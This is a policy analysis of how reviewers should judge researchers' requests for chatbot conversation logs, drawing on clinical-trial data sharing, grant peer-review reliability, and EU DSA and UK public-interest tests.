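ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a consortium of drug companies and research funders, reviews requests in three stages, according to its *Review of Requests*. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, checks that the application is complete, that the applicants intend to publish and that the team includes a qualified statistician. The companies then check feasibility. Finally, an independent panel considers the scientific rationale, the methods, the publication plan, conflicts of interest and the team's qualifications. Applicants cannot appeal.

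Vivli, a non-profit platform, lists studies from 59 contributors, each of which chooses whether to use the platform's review panel. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), the panel has a chair and three members, who bring expertise in areas such as statistics, clinical trials and ethics, as well as a lay perspective. They conduct a "high-level review", looking for any reason to reject the proposal. The companies check feasibility first and cannot overturn the panel's decision, although some may decline requests that do not meet their own sharing criteria.

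The results below come from Ross and colleagues, CSDR's *Metrics* and Vivli.

| Organisation | Requests | Decisions | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA (Johnson & Johnson data), to August 2018 | 100 | 90 approvals, no rejections | 11 of the 82 projects that had received data |
| CSDR, to April 2024 | 757, of which 593 reached the panel | 484 approvals, 91 rejections or invitations to resubmit | 129, against 374 projects for which data was ready |
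| Vivli, to October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 approvals, 281 denials | 646 papers, not counted by project |

The approval rates look high, but they leave out much of what the reviews did. YODA rejected nobody, yet its reviewers sent 36 of the 100 proposals back for clarification or more detail. CSDR's panel approved 84% of the proposals it decided, after about 160 others had dropped out or failed the earlier checks. At Vivli, applicants withdrew 865 requests, about three times the number of denials. (Vivli's categories overlap and add up to more than the total, perhaps because one request can go to several companies that give different answers.)

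Many refusals of requests for clinical trial data were about feasibility. The US National Cancer Institute approved 93% of requests for data from one large screening trial and 89% for another. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, the main reason for refusal was that the available data could not support the proposed study's aims. By April 2026, Vivli listed 25 requests that companies had refused because the trials had never collected the data. One was for a study of how two prostate cancer drugs affect sexual function.

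The publication rates are weak evidence of whether the panels choose well. They do not show what the rejected projects would have produced, and 162 of CSDR's teams still had access to their data when it compiled the figures. YODA's total has also grown since its 2018 figures, reaching 215 publications from 166 projects by January 2026. The 2018 figures do show why some projects fail. Of the 82 teams that had received data, 19 had given up because they were busy with other work or lacked the statistical skills to use the secure platform. A panel that looked only at the research question would have missed these feasibility problems. Unlike CSDR, YODA did not require a statistician on the team.

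All three organisations rely on the company to check feasibility, since only the company knows exactly what data it holds. This lets the company refuse requests for other reasons. CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* lists three proposals that needed data the trials had not collected, and four that competed with a company's own publication plans, which has nothing to do with feasibility. YODA handles such overlaps better. The company reports any similar analysis it has under way, and YODA tells the applicant, who can go ahead regardless. YODA also publishes the company's assessment. An access body for AI data should probably copy both rules.

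Pfizer, which shares its data through Vivli, reviews requests itself and sends those it rejects on scientific merit to an independent panel for the final decision. This saves the panel time, because it reads only those proposals.

### How chat logs differ from trial data

A completed trial has a fixed number of participants, and its data usually comes with a protocol and definitions of each variable. Of the 270 Johnson & Johnson trials on YODA's list in 2018, 256 came with a protocol and 243 with a statistical analysis plan. The company has routinely used a standard data format since 2003, so researchers can reuse software from one trial to the next. If a proposal needs the participants' weight, a reviewer can check whether the trial recorded it.

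Chat logs, unlike trial data, were not designed to answer a research question, and the company keeps adding to them and changing the model. They have no column for "user refused help", so the psychiatrist's team would have to create that variable, most likely by having an AI model label every conversation. The Center for Humane Technology points out that measures of AI's psychological effects are new and unvalidated, and that most research groups define their own. It adds that AI judges have known biases, such as favouring text from their own model family, and that a harm may take dozens or hundreds of messages to develop. A panel reviewing a request for trial data can often take the measurements for granted, but in a study of chat logs they may be the weakest part.

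This problem is worse for rare events. If we loosely apply OpenAI's 0.15% to conversations, about 300 of the psychiatrist's 200,000 would involve suicidal intent. A classifier that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 270 real cases and about 2,000 false ones, so only about one in eight flags would be correct. The team could find the real cases by reading the flagged conversations, but only if the terms of access allowed it, and those of Anthropic's pilot did not. Reviewers therefore cannot assess the method until they know in what form the researchers will get the data.

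Delays also matter more for chatbot data than for drug trials. A drug trial from 2005 is still evidence about the same drug, whereas developers often replace their chatbot models. The four proposals from 2021 for which CSDR reports a complete timeline took an average of five and a half months from submission to data. By then, a developer might have replaced the model that the psychiatrist wanted to study. That would defeat the purpose of a study meant to warn current users, but it would matter much less for a study of how people respond when a chatbot urges them to get help. Reviewers should ask whether a study's value depends on the model still being in use.

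### How far expert reviewers agree

A merit grade is useful only if it depends more on the proposal than on the reviewer. Most of the evidence about this comes from research grants, and it isn't encouraging.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, all graded from 1 to 7. It estimates reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the applications. For a single reviewer, this share ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders, so most of the variation came from other sources.

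Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A panel of four, the size of Vivli's, would have a reliability between 0.47 and 0.62 at these funders. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. Few funders could manage that many, and those in the study averaged between three and five.

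These figures make the reviewers seem more erratic than they were. On the seven-point scale, a reviewer's score differed from the average for the application by only 0.57 points. Reliability was low partly because the applications had similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. The reviewers broadly agreed that most applications were fairly good, but not on which were best.

Choosing different reviewers would probably not help much. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers picked for their subject expertise disagreed with one another more than ordinary panel members did, by about 15% of the average. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the difference may come from the kind of applications experts received.

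An experiment avoids that problem, because the researchers control what the reviewers see. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 participants scored a strong simulated proposal, and about 200 scored each of three versions with planted weaknesses. On a scale where 2 meant outstanding, 3 excellent and 5 good, the strong proposal averaged 1.95, the version with a risky research approach 3.49, and the version with both a risky approach and a risky investigator 4.03. As a group, the reviewers noticed the flaws, but they disagreed about how serious they were. About 55% gave the strong proposal its most common score, while only about 30% gave the version with a risky approach its most common score.

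Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked at 725 real biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers who did not confer. They treated the top 15% by average score as fundable. The two reviewers agreed on fundability for 81–82% of the weaker applications but for only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this gap arises because few scores passed the threshold, so two reviewers scoring almost at random would still often agree that an application fell short. The reviewers' scores also differed more on the weaker applications. The result therefore suggests that reviewers agree more on which applications are not excellent than on which are, but not that they can judge exactly how weak an application is.

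*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU fellowship and training scheme, found by contrast that agreement between reviewers was generally very high, even before they met to discuss their scores. This is probably partly because the scheme is very competitive and the proposals are of high quality. If nearly every proposal scores well, reviewers will agree on the scores even if they can't tell which proposals are better.

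These studies support using merit as a minimum standard more than as a fine-grained score. On average, reviewers notice serious flaws, but they are poor at ranking sound proposals. Applying this to data requests is an extrapolation, because the evidence comes from grants, where applicants compete for money. Reviewers of data requests have an easier task, since they can decide whether there is a reason to refuse a request without comparing it with others.

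### Screening out unsound work or choosing the best

Data also differs from grant money because two teams can use copies of the same data, while money given to one team is no longer available to the next. Ranking studies is error-prone, and the access body gains nothing by it when both studies are sound, so it can approve both. *Publishing descriptions of non-public clinical datasets* recommends this kind of review, proportionate and "without introducing unnecessary barriers". Screening also protects unglamorous work. Of YODA's first 100 requests, 24 aimed to validate earlier studies, and reviewers looking for the most original ideas might well have ranked those last.

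The argument against this is that extracting data the first time takes much more work than copying it. Somebody has to find the right records, remove identifying details and check the result. One applicant to YODA asked for data from all 123 trials then on its list, and YODA estimated that preparing them would take more than six months. The applicant settled for the trials that were ready. Chat logs could be even harder to prepare, because users can mention their own names, employers and illnesses anywhere in a conversation. Even Anthropic's pilot, which released no conversations, was slow and expensive.

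Preparing all data in advance would waste effort. Johnson & Johnson prepares data mostly on request, and researchers had requested 68% of the trials on YODA's list by 2018. Ross and colleagues put the figure at about 15% for platforms that prepare data in advance. However, preparing a single unusual study on request can take someone months.

Reviewing proposals takes staff time. CSDR received 757 proposals in almost eleven years, about 70 a year. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications under the DSA within a year. These were only intentions, and they mainly concerned social media. Still, grading 602 applications to the 0.75 standard, with 8 to 14 reviewers each, would take about 4,800 to 8,400 reviews. Having two or three competent readers check each application for serious flaws would be much more realistic.

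It makes sense to match the depth of review to the work a request requires. When researchers want an existing extract, reviewers need only check that the study is sound. Each further copy of private conversations adds some risk, but reviewers can weigh that separately. When a study needs a new extract, reviewers can fairly ask whether the question justifies the work and whether a slightly different extract would also serve other researchers. For example, if a company had to prepare crisis conversations for the psychiatrist, it might add the fields that a researcher studying teenagers would need. Reviewers need to rank requests only if there are still more sound ones than staff can handle.

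### Studies that cannot start with a hypothesis

Merit reviewers usually want a precise question and a plan for answering it. People who ask for chat logs often cannot supply either, because they have not seen the data. The psychiatrist, for example, does not yet know how real people refuse help. A study of this would be worthwhile in itself. It would be *exploratory*, meaning that it would look for patterns rather than test a hypothesis.

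A reviewer who insists on a hypothesis will either turn away studies that lack one or encourage applicants to make one up. The opposite mistake is to let researchers search without limits and publish whatever they find. If a team makes 100 comparisons where no real difference exists, about five will look significant by chance at the conventional 5% threshold. A paper that reported only those five would look convincing, but its findings would be false.

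Even researchers who begin with a plan tend to depart from it. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress (2022) compared 48 approved YODA requests with the resulting papers. The main objective fully matched in 33 cases and the broad statistical method in 39, but no paper matched its request in every detail, most often because the team used fewer trials than it had requested. Ross and colleagues reported in 2018 that all the papers submitted by then described the analyses in the original proposals, but their comparison was looser. The researchers at the Congress, who included YODA's co-founders, recommended that authors explain their departures from the plan, and did not conclude that the teams had misbehaved.

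Reviewers could judge an exploratory study on how it will guard against chance findings. The simplest safeguard is for the team to explore one part of the data freely and write down its hypotheses before the access body releases the rest to test them. This suits chat logs better than trials with a few hundred participants, because chat logs are plentiful. However, the psychiatrist's 200,000 conversations might contain only 300 relevant ones, so that sample might have to be larger.

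Applicants could also learn more about the data before they apply, most easily from a catalogue. The DSA already requires one, and a useful one for chat logs would list the fields, the model versions, the languages, how long the company keeps conversations, and rough counts of common topics. *Publishing descriptions of non-public clinical datasets* proposes that journals publish similar descriptions of clinical data. But companies write the catalogues, and they differ in how readily they go beyond them. CSDR reports that when researchers asked through it about trials not on its list, GSK answered positively for 216 of 303 and Eisai for 6 of 67. Differences between the trials may explain some of that gap.

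The psychiatrist could learn from a catalogue that the logs exist, but not how people talk in them. To learn that, the team would need to read a sample, perhaps a few hundred conversations, in a secure environment. It could practise beforehand, without the company's help, on public collections such as WildChat. These may be unrepresentative, but they would be enough to show that a classifier mistakes song lyrics for suicidal intent.

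The most thorough remedy is a two-stage application. YODA's inquiry service, which lets researchers ask whether a trial is available before they write a proposal, is a modest precedent. By August 2018 it had received 161 inquiries, of which 31 led to a full request, and half of the answers took 15 days or less. For chat logs, researchers could first submit a short application for a small sample, and reviewers would check only that the question is sensible and the team competent. The team would then submit a full proposal with a method it had already tried on the sample.

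The drawback of two stages is delay. If Coimisiún na Meán treated them as separate applications, the psychiatrist could wait 80 working days twice, or 32 weeks in all, before starting the main analysis. YODA aims to decide within 30 days. A regulator could shorten the second wait by reviewing only the parts of the proposal that had changed since the first application.

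## Public interest and sociopolitical relevance

A study can be scientifically sound and still benefit only the company. For example, a researcher might ask for a million chat logs to find out which wording of a crisis-line message makes users least likely to close the app. Even if the design is flawless, the main effect might be that people spend more time in the app. Reviewers therefore need to assess scientific merit and *public interest* separately. Public interest is the expected benefit of a study to people other than the researchers, their funders and the company.

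The test matters because most of the people in the logs never agreed to take part in research. In *Smart Data Research UK Public Dialogue 2025*, Farrow, Ridpath and colleagues (2025) report on workshops in which 72 people from across the UK spent 16.5 hours discussing research on data such as shopping and social media records. Participants were surprised to learn that scientists may reuse personal data without explicit consent when the research is necessary and in the public good. They found the public-good condition strongly reassuring and came to see it as an essential safeguard.

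A public interest condition protects people only if reviewers know what it means. The National Data Guardian's *NDG public benefit guidance* (2022), which covers health and care data, describes public benefit as essential to public support but often poorly understood. An access body could define public interest by a closed list of topics, an open test of benefit, or whether everyone can read the results.

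### A closed list of harms

The DSA gives researchers access to data only for studies of systemic risks in the EU or of companies' measures against them. Article 34 groups those risks under four headings. The example studies below are hypothetical.

| Heading | What it covers | A study that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Illegal content | Whether ChatGPT's search answers link to shops that sell counterfeit medicines |
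| (b) | Fundamental rights, including privacy, media freedom and pluralism, non-discrimination and children's rights | Whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who mention that they are immigrants |
| (c) | Civic discourse, elections and public security | Whether its answers about candidates contain errors |
| (d) | Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | What happens after people refuse its advice to call a crisis line |

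The psychiatrist's study qualifies on two grounds. It concerns a risk to mental well-being, and the crisis-line message is one of the company's measures against that risk. The list helps regulators because legislators have already made the political choice of which risks qualify, so a Digital Services Coordinator does not have to decide whether suicide matters more than unemployment.

A lot of valuable research falls outside these headings. An economist who wanted to know whether companies hire fewer junior programmers after adopting ChatGPT would find no heading for jobs. The economist might try heading (b), because the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) introduces its list of rights with "in particular", which suggests that other rights count too, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to engage in work. But hiring fewer people does not normally violate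 that right, so the argument would be weak. A linguist studying whether people write shorter sentences to a machine than to each other would have no harm to point to.

Article 34 also covers only negative effects. A team that suspected chatbots relieve loneliness would have to present its work as a study of a risk, or of a measure against one. According to the policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, the required purpose is the only condition that restricts the research geographically. A psychiatrist in Berlin, for example, could ask for data on Brazilians only if it helped to explain a risk in the EU.

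General research on how a service works is a borderline case. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, argues that it should qualify because researchers need baselines to assess a risk against. That seems right, since the psychiatrist cannot tell whether people are more likely to leave abruptly after refusing help without knowing how often they leave abruptly after an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

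Marsh, who works at AlgorithmWatch, also tested how clear the list is. He collected more than 30 real cases of possible systemic risk, picked out seven "grey area" ones, and asked outside experts to argue for and against individual cases. They often reached very different conclusions, disagreeing about how to weigh free speech against other risks and whether a risk counts as systemic without evidence of real-world effects. The exercise shows that a list written into law leaves a lot to interpretation. It cannot show how often regulators would disagree, because only five experts sent full written answers, mostly from campaign groups and other civil society organisations.

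Applicants for data need not settle those disputes. They have to show that a study would help people detect or understand a risk, which is easier than showing that the risk is real. A coordinator who demanded proof of harm would be asking for the study's results before granting access to the data needed to produce them. A study that might find no harm should meet this requirement, because learning that a feared risk is small also improves understanding of it.

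Marsh worries that the coordinators' decisions on data requests could become a kind of case law on what counts as a systemic risk, which companies and auditors might then rely on. A refusal based on a narrow definition could therefore do damage beyond one project. The reports that EU regulators publish together carry a similar danger. The first, published in November 2025, identified prominent and recurring risks, including illegal content, dangerous products and risks to minors, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025). *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique from the Berlin research institute HIIG, urges the regulators to examine companies' risk assessments critically and draw on outside research. That would be difficult if coordinators approved only studies of risks already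 in the report.

### The UK's open test

The UK has a broader test for data held by public authorities. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, these authorities may share de-identified records with approved researchers if the research is in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers and their projects. By July 2026 it had accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects, according to its consultation on revising the rules, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026).

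The authority gives "public interest" the same meaning as "public good" in a 2007 statistics law, which includes informing people about social and economic matters and helping to develop and evaluate public policy. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) turns this into six purposes. A project's primary purpose must be at least one of them:

- to provide evidence for public policy;
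- to provide evidence for public services;
- to provide evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy, society or people's quality of life in the UK;
- to replicate, check or challenge existing research, including official statistics;
- to significantly extend understanding of social or economic trends;
- to improve the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research.

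The economist who failed the EU test would easily pass this one. So would the team studying loneliness, since the benefits of chatbots count as much as the harms. Replication is also a valid purpose by itself. The linguist might still fail, because a change in how a whole population writes might count as a social trend, but research on grammar for its own sake probably would not. The six purposes suit social statistics, but an access body for AI data would need to add a seventh for basic science.

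Almost anyone can claim to pass such a broad test. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Defining the Public Good in Applications to Access Public Data* (2021) examined 12 applications to the Research Accreditation Panel, which oversees the scheme. The form had a box for each kind of public benefit, and applicants had to fill in at least one. All 12 claimed to provide evidence for policy, and 10 claimed a significant benefit to the economy, society or quality of life. Only three said they would significantly extend understanding of social or economic trends, and one offered to replicate, check or challenge official statistics.

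Reviewers cannot distinguish between applicants by a claim that all of them make. The study suggests that applicants may emphasise policy because they expect it to improve their chances, and may avoid the word "challenge" in case it offends. Twelve applications are too few to establish either explanation, but a researcher asking OpenAI for data would have at least as much reason to be tactful.

The panel considers public benefit alongside analytical merit, feasibility, privacy and ethical review. Under its June 2026 terms, set out in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), it does not handle most of the routine work. The secure data centres check applications against an approved tool, the authority accredits those that comply, and the panel decides those that need independent advice.

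The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) record two of the panel's decisions. The panel accredited a programme on health, work and inequalities after questions about its method. It had more concerns about "Analysis to Incentivize Business Growth", for which the tax authority had not yet agreed to release its data. Members said the application needed more research questions and a clearer link to an earlier project. Until the tax authority agreed, they accredited it only as an exploratory project using the statistics office's own data. No member is recorded as objecting that the work would not benefit the public. One meeting is thin evidence, but it fits the pattern in the applications, where the public-interest test seems easy to pass and reviewers spent their time on method and permissions. The panel promises in its terms to provide summaries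 of rejected applications with reasons, which would show whether a project ever fails on public interest alone.

The UK panel normally expects the data's owner to agree before it considers a project, and an access body for AI data should not copy this feature either. At the May meeting, members discussed the risk that applicants might use an early approval to put pressure on data owners. That concern is reasonable when the owner is a tax authority with legal duties of confidentiality, but an independent finding of public interest is useful largely because it can put pressure on an AI company that would rather not release its data.

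### Free publication as a substitute

Both systems also require researchers to make their results freely available. An access body could go further and make free publication its only test of public interest. The argument for this is that reviewers are poor at predicting which research will prove useful, but they can check whether a paper is free to read. They would also have no reason to favour one subject over another.

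Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) write in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* that the US Census Bureau does only limited vetting of the content of studies that use its confidential data. A study must have statistical merit and must not threaten the bureau's mission or reputation. They approve of the bureau focusing more on methods than on outcomes.

But free publication does not show that a result benefits the public. A paper on the time of day when people ask chatbots for football scores could be free, accurate and useless. Such a study would do little harm with most data, but with private conversations it would expose people to some risk without benefiting anyone.

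Reviewers also have to rely on researchers' promises to publish, and teams that abandon their projects, as some of YODA's did, never keep them. An access body can enforce these promises only after it has shared the data, for example by refusing further data to researchers who never reported on what they received.

Sometimes full publication would harm the public. If the psychiatrist discovered which phrases most reliably make a chatbot drop its safety advice, a paper listing them would help people bypass that advice. The 2018 UK criteria require researchers to publish all results. The revised draft in the UK Statistics Authority's 2026 consultation would let the authority, in exceptional circumstances, allow researchers to delay publication or omit details that would jeopardise the research's contribution to the public interest. The authority would have to put the justification on a public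 register. This is a sensible exception for AI research, mainly because details could be left out only to protect the public interest, not to spare the data owner embarrassment.

Publication works better as an added condition than as the definition of public interest. Requiring it excludes one clear type of private benefit, studies whose results only the company will ever see.

### Four hard cases

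**AI summaries and news sites.** AlgorithmWatch wants data from Google to find out whether the company's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, are taking readers away from news sites. The subject clearly qualifies, because Article 34 lists media pluralism under fundamental rights. But the summaries would harm pluralism only if they reduced clicks, the lost clicks reduced publishers' income, and the lower income left people with fewer independent sources of news. Researchers can test only the first of these steps with Google's logs.

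No single request could pass if coordinators required evidence of the whole chain. The first step is worth testing because the rest depends on it and the two sides disagree about it. Google told Reuters that claims of lost traffic are often based on "highly incomplete and skewed data", according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*. That is a good reason to let an outsider see the complete data.

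AlgorithmWatch had already taken a position against Google's AI Overviews when it made its request. In September 2025, the month before, it joined media organisations in a complaint to the German regulator that later received the request. According to AlgorithmWatch's press release, the complaint called AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer" for independent media. Reviewers have reason to examine AlgorithmWatch's analysis plan closely, but its position doesn't make the question less important to the public, and companies defending their products have strong views too. News publishers would gain commercially from a finding against Google, but the public would also gain from knowing whether its news sources can survive.

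The study would meet the UK criteria as evidence for policy or as research on an economic trend. The same question will soon arise for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

A study of internal test results could badly damage a developer if it showed that the company had known its newer chatbot gave up sooner. By definition, the public-interest test excludes the company's losses as well as its gains. The DSA encourages such research, because assessing whether a company's safety measures work will sometimes show that they don't.

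The Census Bureau's condition about its reputation would be dangerous if applied to AI companies. A statistics agency can argue that people will stop answering its surveys if they lose trust in it, so its reputation has some public value. An AI company with the same power could refuse almost any study of its failures. Lancieri and colleagues insist that companies must not be able to block or vet findings. A company may still have a valid complaint that a study is wrong, but in that case independent reviewers should check the method before researchers get access, or the company should publish a reply afterwards.

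Reviewers also should not give a request higher priority because its results could embarrass the developer. If the data showed that people who refuse the crisis line often accept help when the chatbot asks again, other developers would want to copy that practice, and the finding would be as useful to the public as one that embarrassed the developer.

A study whose only clear gain is a better product is hard to judge, because users benefit from better products. If a study made ChatGPT quicker at planning holidays, millions of people would save a little time. A confident applicant could describe this as a benefit to quality of life under the UK criteria. The study would fail under Article 34 unless the improvement reduced a listed risk.

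It would help to ask whether the company would do the work anyway, and whether people other than its customers could use the result. OpenAI has the logs, the staff and a strong incentive to improve holiday planning, so the public gains little from an outside study, and the results might not be useful to anyone but OpenAI's customers. Research on which crisis messages persuade people to call for help would also improve a product, but any developer or helpline could apply the findings if the team published them. Farrow and colleagues' participants similarly accepted commercial involvement more readily when public benefit clearly came first.

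Reviewers who considered only the number of people affected would choose to study a minor annoyance to many people over a serious harm to a small group. Suppose that a chatbot often misreads messages from deaf people whose first language is a sign language, and so fails to notice when they are in crisis. If 20,000 of them use it and it fails one in ten, that is 2,000 people. A minor annoyance that affected one in a thousand of the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU would affect about 80 times as many.

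The DSA tells companies to consider the severity and probability of a risk, so a risk may count as "systemic" without affecting large numbers of people. Some of Marsh's experts favoured a fuller assessment that included the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible and whether anyone can remedy it. Others thought such categories would be hard to apply to new features. The deaf users' case also falls under non-discrimination, which does not depend on the size of the group.

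Members of the public who have had time to think about this tend to agree. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *A UK-wide public dialogue exploring what the public perceive as 'public good'* (2022) found that participants wanted to judge the value of research by need, not by how many people would benefit. The dialogue had 68 participants (Kashef and Cowan, *Exploring UK-wide public perceptions of the 'public good' use of data*). Farrow and colleagues' participants at first wanted research to help the majority, but many had changed their minds by the final workshop, for example about people with rare diseases. They could not agree on how to compare the severity of different harms or on the smallest group that would justify the investment. Neither group was statistically representative or discussed chat logs.

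An access body could avoid the second disagreement by measuring harm within each group, so the important figure for the deaf users would be one in ten. *Better Access* (Abdo, Holan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to public social media posts. It defines influential content separately for each country and language, because a viral post in India reveals little about online discussion in Albania.

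### Relevance to live political questions

*Sociopolitical relevance* is how closely a study relates to a current social or political question, such as an election or a pending law. It differs from public interest mainly in that it depends on timing. The psychiatrist's study would be equally valuable to people in crisis in any year, but its relevance would rise if a parliament were debating safety rules for chatbots, and fall after the vote.

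The case for considering relevance is that some research loses much of its value if it comes late. On 17 February 2024, the day the DSA's rules on non-public data were supposed to take effect, AlgorithmWatch requested data about chatbots and that June's European Parliament elections. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the rules did not properly apply for another 20 months. A study of the same data now could still help with the history of that election, but it would come too late to correct chatbots' false answers before people voted. Ordinary procedures would be too slow even without such a delay. In Germany, an election must take place within 60 days of the parliament's dissolution, long before a coordinator's 80 working days would run out.

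One objection to judging requests by relevance is that it favours topics in the news. When Farrow and colleagues asked what research should achieve, people talked about health, the economy and infrastructure, and rarely mentioned digital technology unprompted. Reviewers who followed public attention might have given chatbots a low priority in 2024 and might give them too high a priority after a widely reported death. News coverage also depends on things that have little to do with harm, such as whether a family sues and so makes the chatbot conversations public.

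Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking applicants to name a decision, who will make it and when, instead of looking for media coverage. For example, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes the European Commission's investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews. Officials will need to reach a conclusion whether or not newspapers are still writing about it. A named decision is also harder to fake than the policy value that all 12 UK applicants claimed. However, governments decide what to legislate on, so applicants studying a harm that governments ignore would have no decision to name.

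The second objection, political bias, is more serious. A reviewer who wants stricter rules for AI may sincerely think that a study likely to support such rules is more relevant than one likely to undermine them. Governments may also use the criterion to steer research. Marsh warns that people could stretch concepts such as "civic discourse" or "public security" for political ends. The UK panel's members must act free of "personal or political influence or judgement", but the rule includes no method for detecting a breach. At least three seats also go to representatives of the government bodies that provide the data.

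The usual reply is that reviewers should judge the importance of the question, not the expected answer. They could ask applicants to word the question neutrally and explain what each possible result would change. For example, "Does ChatGPT favour left-wing parties?" would become "Does ChatGPT treat parties differently?" If a study would matter only for finding bias in one direction, there is a problem with either the study or the reviewer's judgement. Hiding applicants' names, as YODA does, would also help, because a well-known campaigner's name suggests the expected answer.

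Neutral wording deals with bias about answers, but choosing between questions is political too. One team might want to study whether chatbots exaggerate crime by immigrants, and another whether chatbots play it down. Even if both worded their questions neutrally, reviewers would rank the questions differently according to their politics.

It may be better for elected bodies to set priorities openly, before anyone applies, and stay out of individual decisions. The Australian scientist Professor Shine defends this division for research grants in Lab Online's *Independent selection of grants essential for integrity of research system*. He accepts that governments may align funding with national priorities and state them in calls for proposals, but says that scientific merit, judged by independent peer review, should remain the central basis for decisions. The Article 34 list already does something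 similar for data, and it includes elections whichever party is ahead in the polls. A government could still write a biased list, but it would have to do so in public, without knowing which studies it would help.

The remaining objection is that judging requests by relevance puts slow or unfashionable work at a disadvantage. Neither a ten-year study of children who grow up with chatbots nor the linguist's study of sentences is tied to an election or vote. Farrow and colleagues' participants at first wanted research to have immediate effects, but became more willing to wait after they heard how medical research benefits later generations. They did not settle when long-term work should come before urgent needs.

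An access body could use relevance only to decide the order of approved studies. A less urgent study would then wait a few weeks longer but still get its data, provided the queue sometimes empties. If urgent requests keep arriving, it could wait indefinitely, so the body would have to reserve some capacity for such studies.

Urgent research also depends on data collected earlier. To find out whether a chatbot changed its answers about candidates during a campaign, a team needs to know how it answered in the months before. If the company has since deleted those logs, a faster review of the team's request cannot recover them. An access body could approve the collection of such baseline data in years without an election, even though a reviewer judging only current relevance would see no reason to.

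## Non-commercial purpose and the applicant's independence

Suppose the psychiatrist's study is sound and would benefit the public, but one of the co-authors advises a company that makes a rival chatbot. The access body has to decide whether that person should see the logs. People often discuss this under the single word "non-commercial", which covers three different tests:

- **Purpose:** does the project aim at new knowledge, or at profit?
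- **Status:** is the applicant's institution a research body, or a business?
- **Ties:** does the applicant have a financial or personal link to a company that the findings could help or hurt?

An applicant can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. An engineer at a rival developer might want to find out, in her spare time, whether chatbots fail people in crisis. Her purpose is public, but her employer is a business with a stake in the answer. A university lab that a developer pays to find out which replies keep people in the app longest has the right status, but its purpose is commercial and it is not independent. A novelist who wants real conversations as material for a thriller has no link to any AI company, but he plans to sell the book and belongs to no research institution.

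### The EU's wording

Article 40(8) of the DSA, as reprinted by Hannes Snellman, separately requires researchers to be affiliated to a research organisation, to be "independent from commercial interests" and to disclose the funding of the research. None of the conditions requires the project itself to be non-commercial, although the duties to study systemic risks and to publish the results free of charge exclude many commercial projects.

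For the meaning of "research organisation", the DSA refers to a copyright law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). The definition, in the directive's *General Provisions*, has three parts:

- The organisation is a university, a research institute or another entity whose "primary goal" is scientific research, or teaching that also involves research.
- It is not-for-profit, or reinvests all its profits in its scientific research, or has a public interest mission that an EU country recognises.
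- No company with a "decisive influence" over the organisation can get preferential access to the results.

Research organisations may still work with companies, and the directive's preamble mentions public-private partnerships favourably. It counts hospitals that carry out research as research organisations. It excludes organisations that a company controls, for example as a shareholder or member, if that control could give the company preferential access to the results. It is less certain whether an organisation would be excluded if a donor provides most of its funding but has no vote.

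Legislators wrote this definition to settle who may copy protected works for automated analysis without permission. Oh, Vrakas and colleagues (2025) explain in *PETLP* that a qualifying organisation may copy such works even when a platform's terms forbid it, while a company has to obey the terms. The legislators expected minimal harm to copyright holders, but requests for chat logs put private individuals at risk instead. The definition also does not cover what an individual researcher owns or earns, so the independence condition has to cover it.

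Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, warns that countries may interpret the definition differently and that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle it. He also describes a German case about LAION, a non-profit that had included a photographer's picture in an open dataset for training AI. The Hamburg Regional Court held that creating the dataset was non-commercial research, even though companies trained models on it and some LAION members did paid work for such companies. Under the DSA, each of those members would also have to show their own independence.

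### How regulators read "independent"

Under the delegated act, each applicant declares independence from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". Without that qualifier, even an unrelated interest, such as a share in a family bakery, would disqualify an applicant, but Coimisiún na Meán omits it from its summary of the conditions. In its non-binding answers to common questions, Coimisiún na Meán adds that merely being transparent about commercial interests "would not suffice". That answer does not settle whether past funding from a platform is a problem, although this was one of the questions asked.

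The Dutch coordinator, ACM, is more specific in *Vetted researchers*. It gives shares as an example of a direct interest, and a family or social relationship with a director, senior employee or adviser of the company under study as an example of an indirect one. It sets no minimum for either, so a strict reading could exclude anyone whose pension fund holds shares in Google's parent company, or who is still friends with a former colleague now in a senior job at OpenAI.

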